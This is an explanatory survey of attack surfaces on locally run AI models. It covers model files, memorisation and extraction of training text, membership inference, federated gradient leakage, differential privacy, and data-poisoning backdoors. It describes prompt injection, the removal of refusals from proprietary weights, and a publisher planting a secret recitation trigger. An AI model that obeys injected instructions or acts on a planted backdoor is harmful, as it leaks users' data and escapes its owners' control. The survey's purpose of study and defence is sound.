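# Security attack surfaces of locally run AI models: training data, model files and inference

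## What runs on the device, and who might attack it?

A local AI model runs on the user's own phone, laptop or home server instead of in a provider's data centre. The definition in *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), a study that the security consultancy NCC Group carried out for Google, also requires the device that receives the query to do the computing, wherever the model came from. Some local models come with an operating system or a browser. Apple builds them into its recent systems, and Google's Chrome browser downloads one called Gemini Nano. Others are open-weight models, which anyone may download and run with programs such as llama.cpp, Ollama, LM Studio or Jan.

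People run AI models locally for privacy, speed and offline use. But this means that the model, the program that runs it and the computation itself are all on hardware that the model's maker does not control and the user may not secure well. The attacks are easier to tell apart with an understanding of how the device turns a question into an answer.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chat program on a laptop to summarise a letter from a clinic, using a downloaded language model. The program first gathers the typed question, the text of the letter, and any standing instructions it adds to every conversation. A language model reads one continuous run of text, so a chat template joins these pieces together. The template is a program, stored with the model, that lays out the conversation in the same format the model saw in training, with special markers where each speaker's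 turn begins and ends. The one that ships with Google's Gemma 4 runs to about 250 lines, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, a post by the developers of a tool for running local models. The application runs the template again whenever a new message arrives. Once the template has joined the text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a number.

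The next component is the runtime, the program that loads the model file and carries out inference, which means running the trained model on an input to get an output. The runtime reads the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does, into memory. It also sets aside working space and sends the arithmetic to the main processor, the graphics processor or a chip designed for neural networks. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The runtime picks one, appends it to the text and repeats until the model produces the token that marks the end of an answer. Throughout this process, the clinic's letter is in memory, both as text and as the intermediate values the model computed from it.

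The program shows the answer on the screen. If the user has connected the model to tools, such as an email account or a folder of files, the program also checks the output for requests to use them and carries those out. Then it saves the conversation. LM Studio writes chats to the user's home folder as JSON, a plain text format, and Jan keeps the full history of every conversation in its data folder, along with the model files. The summary of the letter may therefore stay on the disk for years. The weights do not change, since the model does not learn from chats in these programs. By contrast, AICore, the Android service that runs Gemini Nano, isolates each request and stores neither the input nor the output afterwards, according to Google.

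### What is in the file

Memory is the tightest limit on a small device. A model with 3 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 6 gigabytes. Quantisation shrinks it by storing the weights with fewer bits. In a common scheme, the conversion program divides the weights into small blocks, keeps one scale factor *s* for each block, and replaces every weight *w* in the block with a small whole number *q* chosen so that *w* ≈ *s* × *q*. Four bits allow 16 values of *q* and shrink the model to about 1.5 gigabytes, while two bits allow only four values and shrink it to about 0.75 gigabytes, plus a little for the scale factors in each case. Apple (2025) trained an on-device model of roughly this size for 2-bit storage, so that the weights could adapt to the rounding during training. With open-weight models, someone other than the maker often does the rounding after training, so the model people run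 differs slightly from the one the maker tested.

Most people who run language models with llama.cpp, or with programs built on it, use a file format called GGUF. The specification, which the Linux distribution Debian carries as *gguf.md*, describes four parts: a short header, a list of named settings (the metadata), a table giving the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights, and the weights themselves. The designers wanted one file to hold everything needed to load a model. Hugging Face's *GGUF*, a documentation page from the largest site for sharing models, adds that the format's many quantised number types make large models feasible on local hardware. Two features matter for security. The metadata can include the chat template, so a person who downloads a model may also be downloading a program. The runtime also locates data in the file using lengths and positions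 written by the file's author, which a malicious author can falsify. An optional field names whoever did the quantising, since a model can pass through several people between its maker and its user.

A request to a proprietary on-device model, which its maker ships inside an app or operating system and wants to keep secret, takes a more guarded route. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, traced requests through Apple's larger model on macOS 27, using only the system's built-in measuring tools. The app sending the request calls a system service instead of accessing the model directly, and the service opens sessions with two processes that run under a separate system account. One process holds two small safety models that, judging by their names, screen the request, and the other runs the main model. The main model's 20 billion weights are kept in a 4.95-gigabyte file in flash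 storage, or about two bits per weight. The process copies only the weights a prompt needs into memory, and Apple says 1 to 4 billion are in use at any time. A single "local model" can therefore consist of several models, processes and files, one of which may be much easier for an attacker to reach than the others.

### Three assets

An attacker can target the training data, the model file or inference, and can do three kinds of damage to each. An attack on secrecy reveals something, an attack on integrity changes something, and an attack on availability stops something from working or makes it too slow or expensive to use.

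Training data is the material from which a model's weights are learned. Most local models are trained elsewhere, so the device receives only whatever traces of the data the weights retain. Apple lists public, licensed and synthetic data among its sources and says that it uses no private data from its users. However, training data is present on the device if an app continues to train the model there. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, gives the example of an app that recognises clothing and tunes its model on the user's own data. During tuning, that data and the corrections computed from it are exposed on the device. The survey also notes that research on phone models has not yet explored this case. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), another review of the field, points out that a model trained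 on personal photos or health records can reveal information about them for as long as it stays in storage, even after tuning ends.

The model file is the file, or set of files, that stores the weights and the settings needed to run them, including the chat template and the vocabulary. It may have cost a great deal to produce. It also determines how the model behaves, so an attacker who changes it can affect every later request until someone replaces the file.

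Inference covers the prompts, attached documents, intermediate values and answers that pass through the model while it runs. It makes sense to include saved chats, since they are records of inference. Inference also covers the processor time and battery charge that a request uses, and any power to act that the user has given the model. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* stresses that an attack on a model at a customer's site takes place in the same environment that holds the customer's data, passwords and perhaps the controls of physical machinery. Some attackers target the model only to reach the computer it runs on.

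### Two situations that are often confused

Much of the writing on "on-device AI security" concerns proprietary models. The maker wants to keep the model secret, and the device's owner may be the attacker. Owners have the hardware, unlimited time, and usually the right to install any software. They may not need to break in to reach the model file. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) reported that Chrome downloads Gemini Nano to desktop computers by default as a file of several gigabytes, and the outlet's guide to the download locates the file in the user's own Chrome folder. Using such a file can be harder, because makers may encrypt or disguise it, or run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the device's main operating system cannot read. A TEE reduces the speed and memory available to the model, and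 it has its own weaknesses. Makers also rely on the law. Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, and Simon complied by opening no model file and reading no process memory, but an attacker could ignore the licence.

Device owners may attack a model for reasons other than theft. NCC Group expects some to alter a proprietary model so that it stops refusing certain requests. The maker then loses control of its product.

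The weights of a downloaded open-weight model are public, so copying them harms nobody, and the victim of an attack is the computer's owner. The owner needs to know that the file is the one its publisher released, that loading it will not damage the computer, and that nobody else can read the conversations. Encrypting the weights would not help with any of these. The attacker already has white-box access, which means being able to inspect a model's weights and internal values as well as its answers. Thieves of proprietary models have to work to get that access. Anyone can download the same open-weight model, look for an input that makes it misbehave, and try that input on a stranger who runs an identical copy.

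Some cases fall between the two, so it helps to ask in each case who wants what protected from whom. A clinic that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its patients' records again has weights to keep secret, and it is both owner and maker. Someone who installs a tampered copy of a commercial app from an unofficial store is the victim of an attack on a proprietary model.

Research has leaned towards the concerns of the model's maker. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences. About a quarter of the attack papers deal with stealing models, compared with half of the defence papers. About a third of the attack papers deal with adversarial inputs, which an attacker has subtly altered to make a model err, but none of the defence papers do. The shares for attacks are rough because they come from only 17 papers. Still, much of the defensive literature deals with model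 theft, which is not a problem for someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

### Attackers, by what they can reach

It helps to sort attackers by access, because access settles most of what they can do.

The device owner can open files, change software and watch the program run, for as long as they like and without being noticed. A model publisher can attack without access to the device, because the user downloads and runs the publisher's file. Anyone who converts, quantises or re-uploads a model also counts as a publisher, even if the original maker doesn't know about them.

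A remote attacker has two main routes. They can put malicious content in an email, document or web page that the user later gives to the model, or they can send requests over the network if the user has left the runtime open to outside connections. A malicious web page can also try to reach the runtime from behind the user's firewall, because its code runs in the user's browser. Many runtimes accept requests on a local network port so that other programs on the computer can use the model, and the page's code can try to send requests to that port.

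The attacker may also be another program on the device. Jan's documentation says that "only you and Jan" can access a user's files, which are protected by standard user-level permissions. On most desktop systems, these permissions block other people's accounts but not other programs started by the same user. A malicious browser extension with file access, or a game containing hidden malicious code, could read the chat history without attacking the model. Programs also share memory and processors. NCC Group lists the graphics driver and the memory shared between the operating system and the graphics processor as places where one program's data may leak to another.

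An attacker may steal the device or its disk. Microsoft distinguishes theft at rest, which targets stored files and keys, from theft at runtime, when a compromised process holds the same material decrypted. Disk encryption protects well against a thief with a switched-off laptop, but it gives no protection against a malicious program on one that is switched on and unlocked, because everything running on the machine can then read the disk.

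Someone near the device can use a side channel, which is information leaked by the physical behaviour or timing of a computation. For example, a chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary with the work it is doing. Some side channels do not require anyone to be nearby, because a program that shares the processor can time its own memory accesses and infer what another program is computing. Tsiatsikas and colleagues therefore say that hardware attacks require either physical proximity or presence on the same device.

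One attacker can also have several of these roles. NCC Group assumes that a state-backed attacker can have all of them, possibly in combination. An ordinary criminal might study a model on a device they own and then use the results to attack other people's devices remotely.

The table lists each asset with the attackers best placed to reach it. A filled cell marks a possible attack, which may never have been carried out outside a laboratory.

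| Asset | Attacker | Secrecy | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Device owner, or anyone with a copy of the weights | Works out whether a given record was in the data, or recovers parts of it | – | – |
| Training data | Model publisher, or a stranger who plants material where publishers collect it | – | Teaches the model a backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger | Trains the model to use more energy per answer |
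| Training data | Another program, during tuning on the device | Reads the personal data in use | Adds false examples | Deletes the examples |
| Model file | Device owner (proprietary model) | Copies the weights | Removes refusals or filters | – |
| Model file | Model publisher | Uses the file to get at other data on the computer | Supplies altered weights or an altered chat template | Supplies a file that crashes the runtime |
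| Model file | Another program | Copies privately tuned weights | Edits or swaps the file | Deletes the file |
| Model file | Thief | Copies privately tuned weights from the disk | Alters the file and returns the device | Keeps the device |
| Inference | Remote stranger | Gets a model with tools to send out private data | Steers answers or actions through hostile content | Triggers very long computations |
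| Inference | Malicious web page | Reads answers from an unprotected local server | Sends its own prompts or changes settings | Keeps the processor busy |
| Inference | Another program | Reads prompts in memory or saved chats on disk | Changes values in memory | Takes up memory the model needs |
| Inference | Thief | Reads saved chats | – | – |
| Inference | Someone physically near | Infers details from power use or emissions | Causes faults in the computation | – |

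### Three adversaries, and which one is practical

Huang and colleagues use broader categories of attacker, based on where the attacker interferes. They first describe four layers that a request passes through on a phone: the input interface, which turns a photo or a sentence into numbers; the model file; the runtime; and the hardware, including any isolated area such as a TEE. An input-level adversary controls only the data that goes into the model. A model-level adversary can copy or change the model file. An execution-level adversary observes or disturbs the computation as it runs, for example by reading the weights out of memory once the app has decrypted them.

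They judge that model-level attacks are often more practical, because a phone's user normally decides what the model sees. To fool an app that identifies skin cancer from a photo, an input-level attacker would have to get a manipulated picture in front of the victim's camera or into the victim's app. A model-level attacker can install the app on their own phone and take the model file apart. In an execution-level attack, watching the model run is practical on the attacker's own modified phone but takes much stronger access on someone else's phone or inside protected hardware.

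The argument is convincing for theft but only partly so for sabotage because, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, having the file does not give an attacker control over anyone else's copy. In one of their examples, an attacker extracts the model from an app that recognises traffic signs, adds a backdoor, rebuilds the app, and triggers the backdoor with a mark placed on a real sign. The attacker can complete the first three steps without access to anyone else's device, but the attack also depends on someone installing the rebuilt app.

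The ranking also reflects what researchers have studied, which is mostly image classifiers on phones. A language model that reads email or web pages takes in text that its user neither wrote nor checked, so the user no longer controls the input. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in that text and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker needs no access to the device, only a way to get text to the model. Huang and colleagues themselves expect that when models are connected to apps and tools, hostile content could cause privacy leaks or unauthorised actions without any change to the model file. Microsoft advises its customers to assume that prompt injection will occur. The model file is probably the most practical point of attack for a classifier inside an app, but the input may well be easier to attack for an assistant with tools.

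Open weights also change the ranking of adversaries. Stealing a model file is pointless when anyone can download it for free, so the model-level adversary who matters to the owner is the one who supplies or replaces the file.

### What running locally removes, and what it gives up

The main benefit of running a model locally is that prompts need not leave the device. A provider then can't log them, lose them in a breach or hand them over, and nobody can intercept them on the way. But this depends on the set-up, and NCC Group points out that a model can count as local even if some data leaves the device. In Jan, a user can switch to a cloud model, and those conversations then fall under the cloud provider's policies. On Apple's systems, an app can choose a server model for requests that the device cannot handle. Google has gone further than most to keep data on the device in Android, where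 AICore has no direct access to the internet and downloads models through a separate component whose source code is public.

However, a local model loses the supervision that comes with a central service. A cloud provider sees requests from all its customers and can notice when many of them show the same odd pattern. It can also correct a faulty model for every user at once by updating its own servers. Microsoft warns that a disconnected device cannot rely on live cloud detection, policy updates or revocation (withdrawing trust from something already installed). The customer has to take over the checks that the provider used to make. A company may have staff for that, but a person running a model on a home server generally does not.

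How much is lost depends largely on who manages the file. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that the browser downloads, updates and removes its built-in models, so Google can still replace a bad one on any computer that goes online. The publisher of a GGUF file can't replace copies that users have saved in their own folders. If the publisher discovers a backdoor and takes the file down, those copies keep working, and their owners may never hear about the problem.

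Running a model locally also removes rate limits. A cloud provider can cap the number of questions an account asks and close accounts that seem to be probing the model. An attacker with a copy on their own computer can query it as often as the hardware allows, without a provider monitoring them, and can read the model's internal values along with every answer.

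## What can a model on a device reveal about its training data?

An attacker who can query a model without limit and read all its weights is well placed to look for traces of the training data. The data itself is normally not stored on the device. The main training set for OLMo 2, a family of language models with published weights and training data, contains 22.4 terabytes of text, according to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The weights of the 13-billion-weight version take up about 26 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so they cannot hold more than a small fraction of that text word for word. Some passages do survive in the weights, but an attacker has to extract them.

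An attacker can try to learn about a model's training data in three main ways. Extraction makes the model produce text from its training data. Membership inference tests whether a record the attacker already has was in the data. Model inversion uses the model to reconstruct an input it might have learned from, such as a picture of a face.

Few studies of phone AI cover these attacks. The survey by Huang and colleagues includes none of them in its five categories of attack, and only two of the 17 attack papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed concern data privacy. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight language models that researchers ran on large computers. A model's weights are the same wherever it runs, but the models that leak the most training data are too big for a phone.

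### Making a model repeat its training text

Training a language model raises the probability it assigns to each token of the training text, given the tokens before it. Usually this teaches the model general patterns, such as grammar. But for some passages, especially ones that occur many times in the data, the probabilities rise so far that the model, given the opening, will reproduce the rest word for word. Researchers call this memorisation. The standard test is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it produces the other 50.

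The chance that a model generates a 50-token passage in full on one attempt is the product of 50 probabilities, one for each token. In an example from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, every token has probability 0.9, so the chance is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005.

That sounds negligible, but the attacker can try again. If *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the passage appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, rearrange this to give the number of attempts needed for a chosen probability of success *P*:

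*n* ≥ log(1 − *P*) / log(1 − *p*)

A 90% chance of seeing the example passage at least once requires about 446 attempts, which would take roughly 12 minutes on a laptop that generates 30 tokens a second. The number of attempts depends heavily on the token probabilities and the passage length. If every token had probability 0.95, 29 attempts would be enough, whereas a 100-token passage with a probability of 0.9 per token would take about 87,000.

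Access to the weights makes it easier to find out what a model memorised from its training data. Anyone with the weights can test whether the model memorised a particular passage by running the passage through it once and reading the probability of every token. They can also look for passages they don't already have by using beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial continuations at each step. Beam search can find a memorised passage that random sampling would take thousands of attempts to produce. A hosted service that returns only finished answers allows neither method.

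Hayes and colleagues also show that the standard test can miss extractable text because it always selects the model's most probable next token. In one example from the open-weight model Pythia 12B, the correct token ranked second at a single point in the passage. The test therefore missed the passage, although ordinary sampling would produce all of it about once in six attempts.

An attacker still has a harder job than a researcher who holds the training data. The attacker has to find a prompt that produces valuable text, then recognise the real text among many invented continuations. Card numbers and phone numbers are easier to recognise as real because the attacker can check them elsewhere.

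### How much text comes out

The book study by Cooper and colleagues covered 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several of the models' makers used for training. The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, about ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that a model would generate the second half when given the first. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. To check the threshold, they ran the same procedure on books published after the models' training, and on a model whose makers had not used whole copyrighted books. Only copyright notices and well-known quotations reached the threshold in these checks.

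Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The clearest exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights. On average, only about 0.6% of passages from Books3 were extractable from it, but the share varied widely between books. Passages with at least a 1% chance of appearing on each attempt covered 91% of the first Harry Potter book, and passages with at least a 50% chance covered 43%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, passages with at least a 1% chance covered only 0.38% of the book.

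The researchers then used beam search to regenerate almost the whole Harry Potter book from its opening characters, "Mr. and Mrs. D". After that prompt, they gave the model only its own earlier output and, whenever it would otherwise have ended the text, the next chapter heading. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

Few people run a model of this size at home. At 4 bits per weight it takes up about 35 gigabytes, which fits on a powerful home server but is too much for a phone. Smaller models memorise much less. Pythia 12B's 1% coverage of Harry Potter was only 0.40%. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) compared three sizes of Llama 2 and found 240 extractable passages of *The Great Gatsby* at 7 billion weights, 535 at 13 billion and 4,324 at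 70 billion.

These last counts include passages with up to five token edits, such as a missing space beside a dash. Near matches matter because a leaked medical note can still reveal private information even if a comma is out of place. For OLMo 2 32B, the standard test classed 0.61% of a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia passages as extractable. Calculating the probability of an exact match raised this to 1.42%, and including near matches raised it to 2.57%.

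Some apparent extraction is only guessing. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data with 5,000 from entries written after the training ended. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which it could not have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent extraction was therefore no evidence of memorisation. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Short matches of the kind that people post as proof that a model "contains" something are weak evidence without such a comparison.

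The same paper distinguishes what a model has memorised from what anyone could extract. For each of several books, the researchers found the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any passage in a newer book by the same author, and counted passages in the older book as memorised if their probability was higher. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but passages that an attacker could expect to obtain word for word within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3% of the book. At the highest of the thresholds, 10⁻²¹, a passage would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Unlimited queries help an attacker, but much of what a model has memorised is still impractical to extract by repeated sampling.

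Famous books are also an extreme case, because copies and excerpts are all over the web. A home address that appears once in the training data is probably much harder to extract than a Harry Potter chapter, although a study of books is not enough to establish that.

### Recovering the examples used to tune a model

Training data can be valuable to its owner even if it isn't personal. After general training, developers tune a model on smaller, carefully chosen sets of questions and answers that teach it to follow instructions, solve maths problems or refuse dangerous requests. Barbero and colleagues call all of this alignment data, and they recovered large amounts of it with a very simple method.

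The method relies on the chat template, which uses special markers to separate speakers. These markers usually enter a model's training only at the tuning stage, so the model associates them with tuning data. The researchers gave the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model wrote a question and answered it. This is difficult to do on a hosted service, which adds the markers itself, but the user of a local model controls the exact text the model receives.

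The researchers generated a million samples from OLMo 2 13B. They then used a second model, which scores how similar two texts are in meaning, to find the closest match to each sample among the 939,000 examples in the first stage of tuning. Comparing the texts letter by letter had found almost no copies, but comparing their meaning found at least ten times as many, by a conservative estimate. In one pair, OLMo 2 had reproduced a multiple-choice maths question and its worked solution but changed most of the wrong options.

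It's not clear how many of these matches are memorised. The researchers chose the similarity threshold by hand, and a model that has learned to write school maths questions could easily generate a new one that resembles something among 939,000 examples. The extracted examples may be useful to a competitor either way. When the researchers tuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 of them, it scored close to the normally tuned model on most of eight benchmarks. It did better on one set of school maths problems (78% against 74%) and much worse at following precise instructions (50% against 66%).

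The attack also worked on a model tuned by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and does not train the model to imitate the questions. The model still reproduced some training questions word for word.

### Testing whether a record was in the data

Membership inference reveals less than extraction, but it can still do harm. If a clinic trained a model only on the records of patients with a certain disease, showing that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

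The attack starts from the model's loss on the record, which is a measure of how badly the model predicts it. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so a low loss suggests membership. It may also just mean that the record is easy to predict, as a standard form letter would be. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, deals with this by training many reference models in the same way as the target, each on a random part of a large pool of data. For any given record, some of these models trained on it and others did not. The attacker looks at how the loss is distributed in each group and asks which distribution fits the target model's loss ℓ better:

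Λ = *f*(ℓ | record in the data) / *f*(ℓ | record not in the data)

Here *f* is the probability density estimated from each group of reference models. A ratio above 1 suggests that the example was in the training data, and the attacker can require a much higher ratio to avoid false positives. An attacker with white-box access can compute the exact loss in a single run, so unlimited queries add little. Most of the computation goes into training the reference models.

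In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, to find out how well the attack can work on language models. They used 128 reference models for each main attack. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. For models that went through an appropriately sized dataset once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest model.

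Few attackers could do as well against a commercial model, since they would have to train dozens of models like it. Attacks that need less compute often do no better than guessing. Some earlier papers reported an AUC of around 0.8, but they used text from after the training cutoff as their non-members, so an attack could succeed just by telling newer text from older text.

Membership inference and extraction are also less closely related than researchers had assumed. An attacker can infer that a record was in the training data even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it. Of the 1,000 records that Hayes and colleagues found most likely to be members of one training set, 713 were members. Even the easiest of these to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

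A fairly accurate test can mislead when members are rare. Suppose an attack detects half of all members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. If half of the people tested are members, 98% of those flagged will be real members. If only 1% are members, about 34% of those flagged will be. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) takes such proportions into account and concludes that earlier work overstated LiRA's effectiveness. It also reports that standard methods against overfitting (learning the training examples too closely) remove much of the attack's advantage without making the model less useful.

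### Reconstructing a typical input

Model inversion is mainly a concern for classifiers, such as a program that recognises the members of a household by their faces. The attacker starts with a random image and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's score for one person. They adjust the image to raise the score, and repeat this until the image becomes recognisable. An attacker who has the weights can calculate the effect of every pixel in a single backward pass, while one who doesn't has to estimate it from many queries.

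The result is an image that the model scores highly, but it may not resemble any training photo. If all the training photos in a category show the same person, the image may resemble that person. If the category is "dog", the attacker learns roughly what dogs look like.

The inversion attack in the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues applies to systems in which a phone runs the first part of a model and sends the intermediate values to a server, which runs the rest. The attack reconstructed recognisable pictures from those values after as many as 42 layers of processing. Users were submitting these pictures at the time, so the experiment does not show that anyone can recover training photos from stored weights.

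### Models tuned on personal data

The risk is greater when someone tunes a model on their own messages or a clinic tunes one on its records. The data is private, and there is usually little of it, so tuning tends to repeat each record several times. That repetition adds substantially to the risk. Hayes and colleagues compared a model trained for one pass over a dataset with an identical model trained for two passes over half of it. Their attack had an AUC of 0.620 against the first and 0.744 against the second. In another experiment, the AUC reached 0.797 after ten passes. A small dataset alone did not have this effect. With a single pass, the attack worked best at around a million examples and less well on much smaller or much larger sets.

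Small models are also easier to attack, because training reference models for them takes less compute. If the target is a tuned open-weight model, the attacker can download one useful reference, the original model before tuning. If a sentence is much more probable under the tuned model than under the original, the tuning data probably contained that sentence or something similar. Barbero and colleagues made this comparison for the model trained with reinforcement learning, and found training questions whose probability had risen from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. A single reference model gives a less precise test than 128 do, but the attacker doesn't have to train it.

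Tuning often leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the results in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that the runtime loads alongside the model. The adapter file is as easy to steal as it is to share, and it contains everything that distinguishes the tuned model from the public one. Anyone who tunes a model on private messages should therefore protect the adapter as carefully as the messages.

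A dishonest publisher could even plan the leak in advance by training an open-weight model, before release, to recite prompts from its training data whenever it receives a secret instruction. If this behaviour survived when a company later tuned the model on its own data, the same instruction might make the model recite the company's prompts. The publisher would not need a copy of the tuned weights, only a way to send the instruction, such as a public chatbot the company built on the model. The publisher would have no such way to reach a model that answers only its owner on a private laptop. The secret instruction is a kind of backdoor, and data poisoning is another way to plant one.

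### What shared updates give away

Federated learning is meant to let many devices train a model together without pooling their data. Each device trains a copy on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which averages them and returns an improved model. The changes come from gradients, which indicate how each weight should change to reduce the model's error. Because gradients are computed from the training data, that data can sometimes be reconstructed from them in full.

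A single layer of a neural network shows why. Suppose the layer multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W* and adds a list of numbers *b*, to give *y* = *Wx* + *b*. If *g* is the gradient of the error with respect to the output *y*, the device computes *g* as the gradient for *b*, and each value of *g* times each value of *x* as the gradients for *W*. A server that receives both can recover *x* exactly by taking any output where *g* is not zero and dividing that output's gradients for *W* by its gradient for *b*. If this is the first layer, *x* is the user's data.

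Averaging over many examples mixes their contributions, so simple division no longer works. An attacker can instead start with made-up data, calculate its gradients, and adjust the data until its gradients match those the device sent. This becomes harder as the device combines more examples and training steps into each update. Cryptographic methods can also add up the updates from many devices without revealing any individual update to the server.

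The operator of a training server may learn something personal without reconstructing any data. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack on federated models that recognise activities such as walking from the motion sensors in wearable devices. Because people move in different ways, a curious server operator could match a sample of sensor data to the participant whose device it came from with up to 92% accuracy. Two standard methods against overfitting lowered the accuracy by only 10 to 20%. The 92% figure can be a misleading guide to the risk from local models in general, because the attacker ran the training server and matched data to a known group of participants. That is much easier than working out whose data went into a finished model on a phone.

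### What differential privacy can guarantee

Methods against overfitting reduce leakage in practice but promise nothing about any particular record. Differential privacy does make a promise. Take two datasets *D* and *D′* that are identical except for one record, and a training procedure *M* that involves some randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible resulting models,

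Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one training record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a very small allowance δ. The guarantee holds even if the attacker has the weights and unlimited queries and computing power, so it suits a model that strangers can download.

Training with (ε, δ)-differential privacy also limits membership inference. An attack that wrongly flags a fraction *F* of non-members can detect at most e^ε × *F* + δ of the members. If ε is 1, δ is negligible and the attacker accepts 1% false alarms, the attack finds at most about 2.7% of members. If ε is 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, and the formula no longer rules out finding every member at that false alarm rate. The model may still leak very little, but the bound does not guarantee it. A claim that a model is "differentially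 private" therefore means little without the value of ε.

The usual way to train such a model is to calculate a separate gradient for each example, shrink any that exceed a fixed size, and add random noise to their sum. This takes more computation and normally makes the model less accurate. Accuracy drops least when there are many examples, because the noise averages out. The problem is worst for someone who tunes a model on a few hundred personal messages, because noise strong enough to hide one message may also hide most of what the others have in common.

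The guarantee of differential privacy has other limits for local models. Whoever trains the model has to build it in, so someone who downloads the finished weights can't add it for the original training data. It also covers one record at a time. If the same secret occurs in ten records, ε for that secret can be ten times as large, and if a "record" is a single message, the guarantee may be worthless for a person who wrote thousands of them. In federated learning, if the server adds the noise, it has already received the exact updates, so participants remain exposed to attacks like the one on motion data. If each device adds its own noise, the server receives less information, but the total noise is usually much greater. Differential privacy also protects only what training puts into the weights, not the original tuning examples if they are still on the same disk.

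## How can a model be made to misbehave through its data or its weights?

An attacker can change what a model does through its training data, when someone compresses its weights, or after the finished file is stored. Earlier changes tend to reach more people, because anything a model learns in training can pass into every copy, while an edit to a stored file affects only the devices that receive that file.

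### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means adding examples to a model's training data to teach it something its developers did not intend. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behavior set off by a trigger such as a rare phrase. If the phrase always comes before a certain kind of text in the training data, the model learns to produce that kind of text after it. Because the phrase hardly ever occurs elsewhere, the model's other answers stay almost the same, and ordinary tests are unlikely to set off the backdoor.

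Attackers may not need to break into anything to tamper with a model's training data, since developers collect much of it from the public web. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens, which few people could do.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. The researchers, mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio. The other half, which included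 only the two smallest model sizes, were trained on half or twice as many. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

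The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and by the end of training the trigger caused increases of more than 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. That model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not noticeably reduce the poison's effect, possibly because larger models learn more from each example.

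The experiment does not show that poisoning would produce a dangerous assistant. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the target behaviour because they could measure it straight after the main training. They did not test whether a backdoor would survive the later tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant, the kind most people run, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. They also leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as misusing a tool in one particular situation, would take more poisoned examples. Their runs used at most about 40 tokens of training text per weight, while developers often train small open-weight models on hundreds or more.

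In a second experiment, the researchers resumed training the open-weight model Pythia 6.9B from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most. But when they continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

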